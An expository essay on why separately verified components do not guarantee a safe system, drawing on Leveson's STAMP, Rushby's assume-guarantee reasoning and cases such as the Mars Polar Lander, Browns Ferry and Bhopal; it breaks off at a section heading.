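# Emergent and compositional safety: why verified components do not guarantee a safe system

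## What it means for safety to follow from the parts

Engineers usually build large systems from parts they have designed and checked separately. Safety engineers have long argued over whether those checks show that the whole system is safe, and the same argument now arises for AI products that combine a model with filters, monitors and human reviewers.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) describes a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. Every pump, valve and control program in such a plant may be doing what its designers specified. If nobody wrote down that the toxins must stay inside, an inspector who checks the parts against their written requirements will find nothing wrong.

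A component is any part that engineers can specify and check separately, such as a valve, a program, an AI model, a procedure, or a team of people. Verification means showing, by proof or test, that something meets its written specification, but not that the specification is right. A hazard is a state of the system, such as a reactor core without enough coolant, that can lead to a loss. Leveson's definition adds that the loss follows when conditions outside the system are at their worst. Plant operators can control what is in the pipes but not the wind, so they have to treat a toxic release as a hazard even when it drifts out to sea.

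Engineers assemble their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Composition of Critical Properties*, separates the claims, the evidence and the argument that the evidence is sufficient, and adds that certification by standards concentrates on the evidence and generally leaves the argument implicit. When the evidence consists of component tests, perhaps nobody has written down why those tests show that the whole system is safe. Many safety cases also rely on defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still stop harm. Each safeguard is also a component with its own specification.

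### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from accidents, whatever the specification requires. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance, so the crash does not change their reliability.

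NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because its parts were reliable but unsafe in combination. The lander was meant to cut its descent engines within about 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, since a longer burn could tip it over. A signal from the magnetic sensor on any one of its three legs was enough to stop the engines. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt normally produced a brief false signal, which the software stored as a touchdown. When the software began to act on the sensors at 40 metres, the stored signal would have shut off the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

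The craft sent no data during its descent, so this account is a reconstruction. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, gives premature engine shutdown as the probable cause. The board could not rule out other causes but had little doubt about this one. Engineers had also unfolded the legs of a sister craft twice at Mars-like cold temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a false signal that lasted long enough to have stopped the engines.

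Leveson counts this as an accident in which no component failed, since the sensors behaved as such sensors do and the programmers had been told that the signal meant a landing. That is true by the specification the programmers worked from, but the software violated the requirements for the lander as a whole, which forbade any use of the sensor data before the last stretch of the descent. Engineers left that rule out when they carried the requirements over into the software specification, so nobody tested for it. The spare sensors, included in case one leg missed the ground, made the craft more likely to detect a landing, but they also meant that a false signal from any one of the three sensors could end the mission.

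Leveson uses human operators as an example of behaviour that is unreliable but safe. An operator who departs from the prescribed procedure is unreliable by definition, yet operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the circumstances. Machines can also be unreliable but safe if designers make them fail into a harmless state. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks will delay many trains without putting any on a collision course.

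Increasing one property sometimes reduces the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse.

Leveson goes further in a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. She writes that she has studied hundreds of software-related accidents over some forty years, and that in none of them did the software wrongly implement requirements that were correct, complete and safe. By her account, the requirements were at fault every time. Accident files are a skewed sample for judging verification, because they leave out coding errors caught before launch. "Complete" is also a demanding standard, since after almost any accident one can name a requirement that would have prevented it. Still, her experience counts heavily against the idea that more checking against the same specification would have prevented those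 accidents.

### Compositional and emergent properties

A property of a system is compositional if one can derive it from stated properties of the parts and the way they are connected. Weight is the extreme case, because the weight of an aircraft is the sum of the weights of its parts, however they are connected.

Traffic jams can arise almost entirely from how cars interact. Researchers in Japan put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, with no bottleneck, and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 kilometres an hour. Small differences in speed made drivers brake gently to keep their distance, the drivers behind them braked in turn, and the effect built up until a cluster of stopped cars formed and moved backwards round the ring. This happens once the density of cars passes a critical value, and density is a property of the group rather than of any single car. The tendency to jam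 is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from interactions between the parts and cannot be found by examining each part alone.

Leveson puts safety in this class. An engineer can test a valve alone and state its reliability, though only roughly, as she concedes, because heat or magnetic interference can affect it. But no one can say whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in and what the other parts do. She compares this to firing a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but much less safe in the mall. Rushby notes that safety, unlike weight, is lopsided, because no single component makes an aeroplane safe but one can easily make it unsafe.

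A property can be both emergent and compositional. The traffic jam on the ring is emergent because no single car contains it, and compositional because it follows from how the cars behave and how they are arranged. Somebody who knows how drivers brake and how many cars are on the ring can predict it. Much of the argument about safety is over whether safety can also be both.

David Chalmers (2002) distinguishes strong from weak emergence in *Varieties of Emergence*. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. His example of weak emergence is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by simple rules. Patterns called gliders form and travel across some of these grids. Few people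 would guess this from the rules, but anyone can deduce it by applying them step by step.

If hazards were strongly emergent in C. D. Broad's sense, no amount of evidence about components would reveal them. Broad, whose 1925 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* treats as the most developed of its school, held that the properties of some wholes cannot follow even from complete knowledge of their parts "in isolation or in other wholes". Engineers get their evidence about a component from those two settings, by testing it on a bench and by reviewing its record in earlier products.

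There is little reason to think that safety failures are strongly emergent. Chalmers finds just one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. The philosopher Mark Bedau, who defends weak emergence, argues that a robust form of it is the only kind we are now entitled to accept. One can derive the Polar Lander's probable crash in a few lines from its sensors, its program and the order of events.

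In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby suspects that "emergence", as engineers use the word, is "more glitter than substance", and that even weak emergence is another name for behaviour that current theories do not explain. If so, a property stops being emergent once someone explains it. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until the model includes the rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot overtake and has to brake. Better models even predict phantom jams, which form for no visible reason.

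But Rushby also describes weak emergence in a second way, which is harder to dismiss. One can compute what the whole will do from what the parts do, but only by simulation, because no accurate description of the system is simpler than the system itself. This differs from Chalmers's "unexpected" because the need for simulation remains even after study has made the behavior unsurprising. If running a system is the only way to learn what it will do, a proof that starts from short descriptions of its components has probably left something out.

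### Three strengths of the thesis

The claim that verified components do not guarantee a safe system can mean at least three things. These meanings are easy to confuse, partly because two of them are called "weak" and "strong", as are the kinds of emergence. The labels are otherwise unrelated, so one can hold the strong form of the claim and believe that all emergence in machines is weak.

The weak form of the claim is that evidence about components is not enough by itself to show that a system is safe. One good counterexample establishes this, and regulators already act on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and it considers other components only as parts of these. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) explains that engineers can still reason from parts to wholes every day because the method works most of the time, which is enough for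 many purposes. People tolerate a laptop that occasionally freezes, but not one that catches fire. Safety has to hold all the time, and when a property of this kind fails, investigators generally find an interaction that nobody expected.

According to the middle form, evidence about components is enough once engineers have also covered every interaction, every assumption on which a component's good behaviour depends, and every hazard. Rushby's research programme aims at this. Engineers would first close off the unintended routes by which one component can affect another, as when one program overwrites another's memory, and then check the remaining interactions, for which formal rules of composition exist. He concedes that guaranteeing critical properties in this way was generally infeasible when he wrote. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*,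 more modestly look for special cases in which engineers can split a safety goal at least partly among the components. "No collision", for instance, is not defined for a brake or a steering unit alone, so each unit needs its own local goal. As Rushby describes their approach, the local goals together should equal the system's goal, except for an unknown remainder that engineers try to make small. He thinks this oversimplifies how local goals combine once components interact.

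The middle form has its own weakness, the word "every". If an accident happens after a thorough analysis, a defender can always reply that the analysis must have missed something. The middle form has content only if engineers can test whether an analysis is complete before an accident happens.

Under the strong form, no such test exists for complex systems because the coverage can never be completed. In *Safety-III*, Leveson says analysis by parts assumes that taking the system apart does not distort the property of interest, and that the interactions are fully known and fairly simple. She thinks these conditions seldom hold in tightly connected systems of people and software. In her Communications of the ACM column, she cites an estimate that one aircraft collision-avoidance system has 10⁴⁰ possible states. That is too many to test exhaustively, but it does not rule out proof, which can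 cover infinitely many cases at once. Her better argument is that a formal proof shows only that two formal models agree, and that no complete model exists of a complex physical plant. Nor can engineers list the things they have not thought of.

Rushby comes close to this when he traces emergent misbehaviour to ignorance. Engineers can verify every property they thought to require, and the system can still fail through one they missed, perhaps because describing it takes terms that nobody uses for the components. He expects such misbehaviour to be widespread, but people can reduce ignorance, and most of his proposals aim to do that or to limit the damage. Leveson also still relies on analysis. She wants engineers to trace the hazards of the whole system down to the components rather than build up from safe components to a safe whole, because she thinks the first is usually possible and the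 second is not. STAMP, her model of accidents as inadequate control, follows from that choice.

The Polar Lander gives some support to both sides. Before the landing, a team of more than fifty senior specialists drew up a tree of possible failures that included a premature touchdown signal. JPL reports that the contractor's description of the software and its testing left the team with no concerns, but the team's assessment of that hazard was wrong. Defenders of the middle form will say that somebody should have run the test, while defenders of the strong form will ask how many other entries on such a list rest on untested descriptions.

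## Proving a system safe from proofs about its components

To rely on evidence about components, engineers need a way to infer from it that the whole system is safe. They cannot check every state of a large system directly. Ten components with a thousand states each can be in 10³⁰ states between them, but checking the components one at a time involves only ten thousand. Such a method would also be commercially useful, because different companies build the parts of an aircraft and the same part may go into many models. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) describes what the industry would gain if a supplier could make the safety argument for a part once, then add only an argument about how it fits into each aeroplane.

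### The assume-guarantee rule

The established method is assume-guarantee reasoning. In its simplest form, if component A always ensures a condition g, and component B ensures a property P whenever g holds, then A and B together ensure P. The statement about B is an assume-guarantee contract, which specifies how B will behave if its surroundings meet given conditions. Whoever checks B needs to know only that A ensures g, so the proof about B still holds if a supplier replaces A with another device that ensures g.

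For example, a car might have a sensor that reports an obstacle within 50 milliseconds and a controller that applies the brakes within 100 milliseconds of getting a report. Here g is "a report arrives within 50 milliseconds" and P is "the brakes go on within 150 milliseconds". At 20 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres in that time. Separate teams can prove the claims about the sensor and the controller without building the car.

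Often the dependence runs both ways. A guarantees p as long as B maintains q, and B guarantees q as long as A maintains p. Engineers would like to conclude that the pair guarantees both, and Rushby says they may, under certain technical conditions. Without those conditions, the argument is circular. For example, if each component is guaranteed to act once the other has acted, both guarantees hold even if neither ever acts. The argument works if p and q both hold at the start, and each component maintains its property through the next moment whenever the other has maintained its own so far. Then there is no first moment at which either property can fail, so both always hold.

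Engineers can also start with a requirement on the whole system and derive requirements for its components. Filippidis and Murray, in *Layering Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, give an algorithm that constructs component specifications which together satisfy the specification for the whole. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) divides the guarantees of an autonomous ferry among the parts that monitor the surroundings, plan the motion and hold the vessel in position. One of the listed conditions is that the positioning system moves the ferry into the desired state. Writing this condition down gives the makers of the positioning system a requirement they can check.

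The best practical evidence for building on verified parts comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) presents it as a sign that engineers can now verify software complex enough to be useful. Its leading example is seL4, a microkernel, or small operating-system core, whose developers have proved its code correct. *Formal Methods at Scale* (Fisher) describes how the engineers divided up one vehicle's computer. They put all the security-critical code in one partition and the camera software in another, and let a team of professional attackers install their own code beside the camera software. According to Cofer (2018), the attackers had all the documentation, source code and analysis results. DARPA reports that they could not get out of their partition on an unmanned version of a Boeing helicopter,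 even when the engineers repeated the test in flight with two test pilots at the controls. DARPA (2025) says that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries now use the programme's tools.

The HACMS researchers proved a strong security result. They showed, for example, that the vehicle would act on authenticated messages and was protected against forged ones. They did not have to prove that the pilot's commands were wise or that the flight controls suited the weather. Rushby explains that partitioning alone is enough for properties that can be stated as the absence of an information flow, such as "nothing passes from the secret files to the public ones". Most kinds of safety also depend on what the components compute and how they work together.

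### Two ways for the proof to fail

Now suppose someone adds a logging component to the car. It copies sensor readings to a recorder over the data bus, the shared wiring that also carries messages between the sensor and the controller. At a busy moment the logger fills the bus for 200 milliseconds. The sensor still sends its report within 50 milliseconds, the controller still brakes within 100 milliseconds of receiving it, and the logger records everything it should. But the report has to wait for the bus, so the brakes go on after 350 milliseconds, and by then the car has travelled 7 metres instead of 3.

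The proof depended on when the sensor's report arrives, but the sensor's specification covered only when it is sent. These times are nearly the same when the bus is free, so nobody wrote down that the proof required a free bus.

Rushby expresses this failure in a formula. Engineers verify that A and B together deliver P (A||B ⊢ P) and that A and C together deliver Q (A||C ⊢ Q), but when all three run together, P fails (A||B||C ⊬ P). In the car, A is the sensor, B the controller and C the logger, and Q is the requirement that the recorder gets every reading. Rushby is particularly concerned with cases where a breakdown in C disturbs A and B, but P can fail without C breaking down, as the logger shows. One of his examples is the interaction of telephone features. If Alice's telephone refuses to call Carol, and Bob's forwards his calls to Carol, Alice can ring Bob and reach Carol, although both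 features worked as designed. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a result of the same form for the pooled capabilities of AI agents.

The formula seems to conflict with ordinary logic, in which adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. If A, B and C were true and complete descriptions of the three components, P would still hold after C was added. The rule of inference is sound, so one of the descriptions must be wrong or incomplete. "The sensor's report arrives within 50 milliseconds" was true of the sensor on a quiet bus and stopped being true when the logger joined. A defender of compositional proof can therefore argue that engineers only need better descriptions, but engineers have to know about the logger, or at least about the bus, before they can tell that this description is inadequate.

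The other cause of failure Rushby describes is a requirement that nobody thought to state. A car could satisfy "brakes within 150 milliseconds of an obstacle" by braking all the time. If its designers never required it not to brake on a clear road, they could verify every contract in the car and it could still cause a pile-up. Assume-guarantee reasoning doesn't help here, because engineers can use it to prove only the properties they specify.

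The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) describes a real case much like the crowded bus. On 19 August 2006, both pumps that recirculate water through the core of the Browns Ferry 3 reactor stopped, leaving it at high power with low flow, a condition in which it may become unstable. The operators shut it down by hand, as their procedures required. The plant's owner found that heavy traffic on the computer network had frozen the controllers of both pumps. The controller of a water-purification unit on the same network had failed at the same moment. Every device on such a network must spend time reading each broadcast message, including those meant for other devices, so enough messages can lock it up.

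Browns Ferry differs from the car example in that the pump controllers did malfunction. But on-site tests confirmed that they would malfunction at traffic levels the existing network could carry, so the weakness could have been found beforehand. The investigators never determined whether the purification controller had flooded the network or had itself failed because of the excess traffic. None of the frozen devices counted as safety equipment, so an engineer who examined only safety equipment would have had no reason to look at them.

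Engineers can repair the car's proof by adding the missing condition to the contract and making someone responsible for meeting it. The sensor might have 40 milliseconds to send its report and the bus 10 milliseconds to deliver it. To promise those 10 milliseconds, the bus engineers have to calculate the longest delay that other messages could cause. In 1994 researchers published a way to do this for CAN, a data bus widely used in cars, and companies built it into commercial tools. Davis, Burns and Bril (2007), in *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis*, count more than 200 later papers that cite this work and more than 400 million CAN-enabled chips made each year. They also show that the analysis was flawed and supply a corrected version. The approach survives, but for thirteen years an otherwise sound proof could have relied on a bus guarantee calculated with faulty mathematics.

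Integrating components is slow even when nothing goes badly wrong. Rushby says car makers can take six months to integrate two components. He blames unanticipated consequences and low-level details such as bus timing rather than the interactions the designers intended.

When formally verified software fails, the fault tends to lie outside the verified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, all designed to run across several computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers. According to a passage quoted in a mailing-list message by Faria (2017), the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the thin layer of code that joins the verified part to everything else. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified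 protocols themselves and found none.

The seL4 project acknowledges the same limit. Its *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM chips, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as advertised. The proofs also assume that no device damages the kernel by writing directly to memory. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so engineers have to verify the drivers of those devices too for the proof to carry over. Otherwise, a disk controller could do to the kernel what the logger did to the sensor. The project adds that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties covers, which is the same problem as Rushby's missing requirement. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean*, warns that building on a verified kernel does not make the whole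 system verified, because so much depends on how engineers design and initialise the rest.

### Why the regulator certifies whole aircraft

Rushby distinguishes verification, which shows that things work correctly, from certification, which must also show that they cannot go badly wrong, even while other things are going wrong. Engineers normally define the interface between two parts by what passes between them in ordinary operation, but a broken part may affect its neighbours in ways that this definition does not cover.

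His example is the tyres of Concorde. In normal use, a tyre affects the rest of the aircraft through the load on the wheels and the heat it gives off after the crew retract the undercarriage. A tyre maker can test for strength, durability and grip on a wet runway, which all follow naturally from the aircraft's requirements. But a disintegrating tyre can also break open the fuel tanks in the wing, and no list of normal interfaces between tyres and fuel tanks would have included that. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on an aeroplane with its tanks elsewhere, so the only way to identify the hazard is to examine the tyre on the aircraft.

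Rushby explains that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies complete aeroplanes and engines rather than their components because components seldom come with a description of how they fail. When examiners assess a specific aircraft, they can concentrate on the hazards that each component poses in it. He concludes that separate certification, in its most general form, is infeasible.

He does think a narrower version might work for programs that share an aircraft's computers. Each program would have a normal contract and one or more abnormal ones, which state what it still guarantees when it or its neighbours have failed. The software for a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, may use sensor data from the engine controller, but it should check that the data are intact and recent, and do something safe if they stop coming. It may still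 have to assume that the engine controller never loses control of the engine altogether, but the engine's certification has to establish that anyway.

When one component falls back to a weaker guarantee, its neighbour may fall back in response and push the first down further, in a domino effect. Rushby would prevent this by ranking guarantees and faults in levels, with normal operation at level 0. Engineers would have to show, for example, that a component delivers level 2 or better whenever its own faults are no worse than level 2 and its neighbours all deliver level 2 or better. Then no fault can cause a worse one in a neighbouring component.

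Rushby advises that no component should let another control its progress. If a sensor waits for the controller to acknowledge each report, no report can get lost unnoticed. But if the controller fails, the sensor waits forever, and every other component that relies on the sensor loses its data too. It is better for the sensor to send the data and carry on, and to build the receiver so that it can cope with a gap.

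All this still depends on failed programs affecting others only through the data they supply. It does nothing for the tyre.

### Splitting a safety goal

*Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (Black and Koopman, 2008) sets out a method that starts from a safety goal, finds every component that affects it, even indirectly, and derives a smaller goal for each. Black and Koopman tried the method on a lift system and a partly self-driving car.

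Their 2009 paper adds mathematical definitions of composable and emergent behaviour. In the form in which Rushby presents the idea, engineers look for local goals g₁ to gₙ that are together equivalent to the system's goal G. If they succeed, so that G holds exactly when g₁ and g₂ and all the others hold, the goal is composable. If the goal is emergent, something is missing, and the equivalence needs a further term:

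G ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ∧ X

X is the unknown remainder, whatever the local goals leave out.

Black and Koopman then tested this approach on a partly self-driving car. They derived goals for its main subsystems and ran monitors for these goals alongside monitors for the goals of the whole vehicle. The subsystem monitors caught some violations of vehicle-level goals but reported nothing wrong during others, so meeting the subsystem goals did not guarantee that the vehicle met its own. The two sets of monitors also detected some safety-related errors that a human tester might have missed.

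Engineers can compare the two sets of monitors to check, before an accident, whether an analysis has left something out. A vehicle-level violation that no subsystem monitor detects is evidence that X is not empty, but a long run without such cases does not show that X is empty. The test also requires a correct statement of the vehicle's goal, so it can reveal an unexamined interaction but not a missing requirement.

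Rushby objects that this oversimplifies how local goals combine, and the braking example suggests what he may have in mind. "The sensor reports within 50 milliseconds" and "the controller brakes within 100 milliseconds" are both reasonable local goals, but joining them with "and" leaves out the bus, so it ends up in X with everything else that nobody has identified. In a contract, one component would assume that the bus is free, and another would have to guarantee it. The objection is logically fair, but an engineer who has not thought of the bus will not put it in a contract either, and the monitors at least give some chance of noticing it.

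### Finding the assumptions

Rushby also sees a practical difficulty in his preferred method. The designers of two general-purpose components probably worked without knowing about each other, so each would have needed luck or unusual foresight to assume exactly what the other guarantees. He suggests that engineers instead calculate the assumptions from a component's design, by working out the weakest conditions under which it does its job. Anyone who wants to use the component can then see what they must provide.

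Rushby demonstrates this on a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. Two identical processors do the same calculation on the same input, and a checker raises an alarm if their results differ. He gave an abstract model of the design to a model checker, a program that searches for behaviour that would violate a stated claim, and had it look for cases where the output was wrong but there was no alarm. Each time the program found one, he added an assumption to rule it out and ran the search again. After he had added four assumptions, the program could prove that the pair worked.

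One of the four was obvious, namely that two faulty processors must not produce the same wrong answer. Another was much less obvious. The part that distributes the input to the processors can send each of them a different wrong value, and the calculation may happen to give the same result for both, so the processors agree on a wrong answer even though both are working perfectly. The distributor might be just a solder joint. If the joint develops extra resistance and the voltage drops, one processor may read the weak signal as a 1 and the other as a 0.

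Engineers who analyse such a design often replace the calculation with a simple one, such as adding one to the input. That would have hidden the problem, because adding one to two different numbers always gives two different results. Once Rushby had found the problem, it was easy to fix by having each processor send the checker its input as well as its result. One case remained a concern, in which the distributor sends the same wrong value to both processors.

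So a machine can find assumptions that people overlook, and can do so while the design is still a sketch. But the search covers only what is in the model. For simplicity, Rushby treated the checker as perfect. He also left out strong radio fields and other causes that could upset both processors at once. Similarly, a model of the car's sensor and controller without the bus would never have led anyone to the logger.

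### Closing off and watching the interactions

Engineers who cannot list every interaction can still try to prevent unintended ones. Older aircraft had this protection almost by accident, because the autopilot and the flight management system ran on separate computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. In newer aircraft, many functions share computers and networks, and partitioning is meant to restore the old separation. A small supervising program stops one function from writing into another's memory or taking all the processor's time, and special network equipment limits how often or when each component may transmit.

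Partitioning would have kept the car safe. With a share of the bus reserved for the sensor, the logger could have filled only its own share, and the proof about braking would still have held. Rushby describes partitioning as preserving prior properties when engineers add new components, a guarantee that A||B||C lacked. He recommends it even for verified software, because neighboring programs may not be verified and because hardware fails at random.

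Partitioning requires settings that specify which components may communicate, which can run to many megabytes for one aircraft, and the partitioning equipment can itself develop faults. Its larger limitation is that it covers shared computers and networks, but not the physical machinery they control. Rushby (2007), in *Compositional Assurance*, distinguishes interfaces that nobody intended, such as a shared processor, from interfaces that engineers overlooked, such as a path through that machinery. Partitioning cannot stop a piece of tyre from hitting a fuel tank, or a hot logging computer from warming the sensor mounted beside it.

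Other unwanted behaviour comes from functions the system doesn't need. A manufacturer may buy a general-purpose component and use only a tenth of what it can do. Engineers can put a wrapper around the component, a layer of code that lets through only the inputs and outputs the system requires. A wrapper on the logger might allow it one message every 20 milliseconds. To write a wrapper, engineers have to know which behaviour is harmful, or at least which is necessary, and the component can still do harm through a function the system needs.

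Monitors check a running component and act when something goes wrong. Some aircraft systems use a very simple monitor that shuts down the main component if it detects a violation of a safety property. Because the monitor is so simple, it has a fair chance of containing no faults. Rushby and the software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood calculate the combined risk, roughly, by multiplying the chance that the main component fails by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. If the main component fails once in a thousand uses and there is a one per cent chance that the monitor is flawed, the combined risk is about one in a hundred thousand. The calculation covers only the property that the monitor checks, so a perfect monitor for late braking would not stop a car from braking on an empty road.

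Engineers can also monitor the assumptions in a contract. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* proposes this for aerospace systems too complex to certify by current methods, with monitors checking the contracts at each level. In the car, the controller could check the age of every reading. In *Compositional Systems*, Rushby suggests a sensor that sends each measurement as a range with a "use by date", so the receiver can tell when the measurement is out of date.

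That lets the system check a formerly hidden assumption many times a second, but someone still has to decide what happens when the check fails. Rushby suggests treating the component that broke the assumption as failed, but raises the possibility that the component doing the checking should be treated as failed instead. In the car, the sensor is not at fault, and shutting it down would make matters worse. Rushby also concedes that monitors and wrappers mostly turn a malfunction into a loss of function. An aircraft with three flight computers can tolerate losing one, but a car with a single braking controller needs another way to stop if that controller shuts down.

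*Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) rightly claims only that contracts let engineers assure some safety properties and control the effects of emergent behaviour, but not eliminate it. Rushby notes, against his own expectation of widespread misbehaviour, that the amount of safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years while the accident rate does not. This is weak evidence for modular proof, since regulators kept examining whole aircraft during that time, but it does suggest that engineers catch most of the dangerous interactions before anyone is killed.

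## Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control

Compositional proof builds up from the components to a claim about the whole. Leveson works in the opposite direction, starting from the losses people will not accept and asking who or what keeps the system out of states that could lead to them.

Leveson turned to this approach around 2000, when she saw that engineers' diligent safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. She blamed their assumption that accidents happen because components fail, and that reliable components therefore make a safe system. She argued instead that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

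Component reliability is not sufficient for safety because of what Leveson calls component interaction accidents, in which every part meets its own requirements but the combination does harm. Engineers usually treat component failures as random, and a spare part is a good defence against a random failure. But an identical spare doesn't protect against a design error, because it contains the same error, which takes effect whenever the same circumstances recur.

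A part that can fail safely does not need high reliability to be safe. A railway signal that turns red when it fails, for example, stops the trains. But not every system has a harmless state to fall back on. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so high reliability is close to a safety requirement for its flight controls.

### Chains of events

Traditional accident analysis explains an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. In one of Leveson's examples, moisture corrodes a pressurised tank until it bursts and throws out fragments. Engineers can break the chain at any link by coating the metal, making the wall thicker, lowering the pressure as the tank ages, or putting up a mesh to catch the fragments. Leveson accepts that this works well for simple physical failures. But the chain leaves out the possibility that a company under financial pressure will ignore the plan to lower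 the tank's pressure, or change the plant so that people have to work beside the tank.

Investigators often call the first event in the chain the root cause, although they could nearly always have gone back further. Leveson says they may stop because they have reached a familiar kind of event, a broken rule, or the first thing that somebody could fix. They may also run out of evidence, or find that going further might embarrass the organisation. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who worked for many years on nuclear safety, suggested that they often stop at an operator because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human being.

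The choice can lead to deaths. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, breaking the control cables that ran through it. The pilot, who had trained himself to fly the aircraft using only its engines, landed safely. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. Yet the door could look properly shut from outside when it was not, and the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974, a cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. The floor collapsed and cut the cables, and 346 people died. The US regulator ordered changes that removed the hazard from all DC-10s only after this second accident.

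Leveson uses this case to argue against explaining accidents as chains of events, but that way of thinking was not really what prevented a fix. After Windsor, government investigators and engineers at the subcontractor that designed the fuselage recommended changes to the aircraft. They saw causes beyond the baggage handler's actions without needing a new theory of accidents, but they lacked the power to make the manufacturer act.

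Analysts also choose how to explain the link between one event and the next. In 1995 the pilot of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, asked to fly the approach that used a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R stood for Rozo on his chart, but in the computer it meant a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request led to the pilot typing R. All of them fit the facts, and they range from a pilot in a hurry to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases.

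### Constraints, controllers and feedback

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as the result of inadequate control. Its three main concepts are safety constraints, control structures and process models.

A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that someone or something must enforce to keep the system out of a hazard. It often applies to several components. In Leveson's chemical reactor example, the constraint governs the settings of the catalyst and water valves relative to each other, so neither valve can satisfy it alone. Constraints can also conflict. An automated train's doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

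The control structure consists of the controllers that enforce these constraints, with their commands and feedback. At the bottom, a program or an operator controls a machine. Managers control the operators through procedures, staffing and budgets, and they learn what is happening from logs and incident reports. A regulator controls the company through rules and licences, and learns from audits and the events the company reports. During development, engineers and their managers control the system's design in much the same way, with tests as their feedback.

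A controller at any level needs a goal, a means of acting, a way to observe the process it controls, and a process model, which is its picture of that process's state. The process model is a set of beliefs in a person and a set of stored values in a program. Leveson attributes many accidents to incorrect process models, including the loss of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, whose captain left port believing the car deck doors were shut.

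The Union Carbide chemical plant at Bhopal, India, had a simple control loop. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that gives off a great deal of heat when it meets water. To prevent a runaway reaction, the operators had to keep the liquid at 5°C or below. They had a refrigeration unit to cool it, gauges to show its temperature, and an alarm set to sound at 11°C. If the tank warmed up, the operators would learn of it from the gauges or the alarm, restore the cooling, and check the gauges to see whether this had worked.

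To save money, the plant turned off the refrigeration, and the chemical usually stood at nearly 20°C. An alarm set at 11°C would have sounded all the time, so managers raised the setting to 20°C. The plant also stopped logging the temperature. The operators had lost their means of cooling the tank and most of their early warning, and they had grown used to a tank some 15 degrees too warm. In December 1984 water got into the tank, and the gas that escaped killed at least 2,000 people, by conservative estimates. An analysis that Leveson quotes concludes that the water would not have caused such a severe explosion if the refrigeration had been running.

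The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out pipes without a safety disc to keep water out of the tank. The company's lawyers argued that it was sabotage. Leveson thinks the difference between a mistake and sabotage matters for legal liability but hardly at all for understanding the accident, because the plant was in no condition to cope with water from any source. In STAMP, the managers are controllers too. The operating manual required refrigeration whenever the chemical was present, so an analyst would also ask who was supposed to make sure managers followed the manual, and how that person would have found out that they had not.

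A control loop can fail at any point. The controller may have the wrong goal or the wrong model of the process it controls. Its command may never reach the machine, or the machine may not respond. Feedback may be missing, false or late. Every command takes time to work and every sensor reports at intervals, so a controller can act correctly on a state that has already passed. When two controllers share a process, each may expect the other to act.

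Rewarding the wrong thing can also spoil feedback. In *Safety-III*, a paper that restates her approach for healthcare, Leveson describes agencies that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Workers reported fewer incidents, so nobody investigated the minor ones or removed their causes, and serious accidents increased.

Engineers can use STAMP, like assume-guarantee contracts, to derive each component's responsibilities from a requirement on the whole system. But a contract proof relies on each component's guarantee once someone has verified it. Engineers using STAMP expect that people and equipment will violate guarantees over the years, so they ask who would notice and what those people could do about it.

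### The Polar Lander as a control loop

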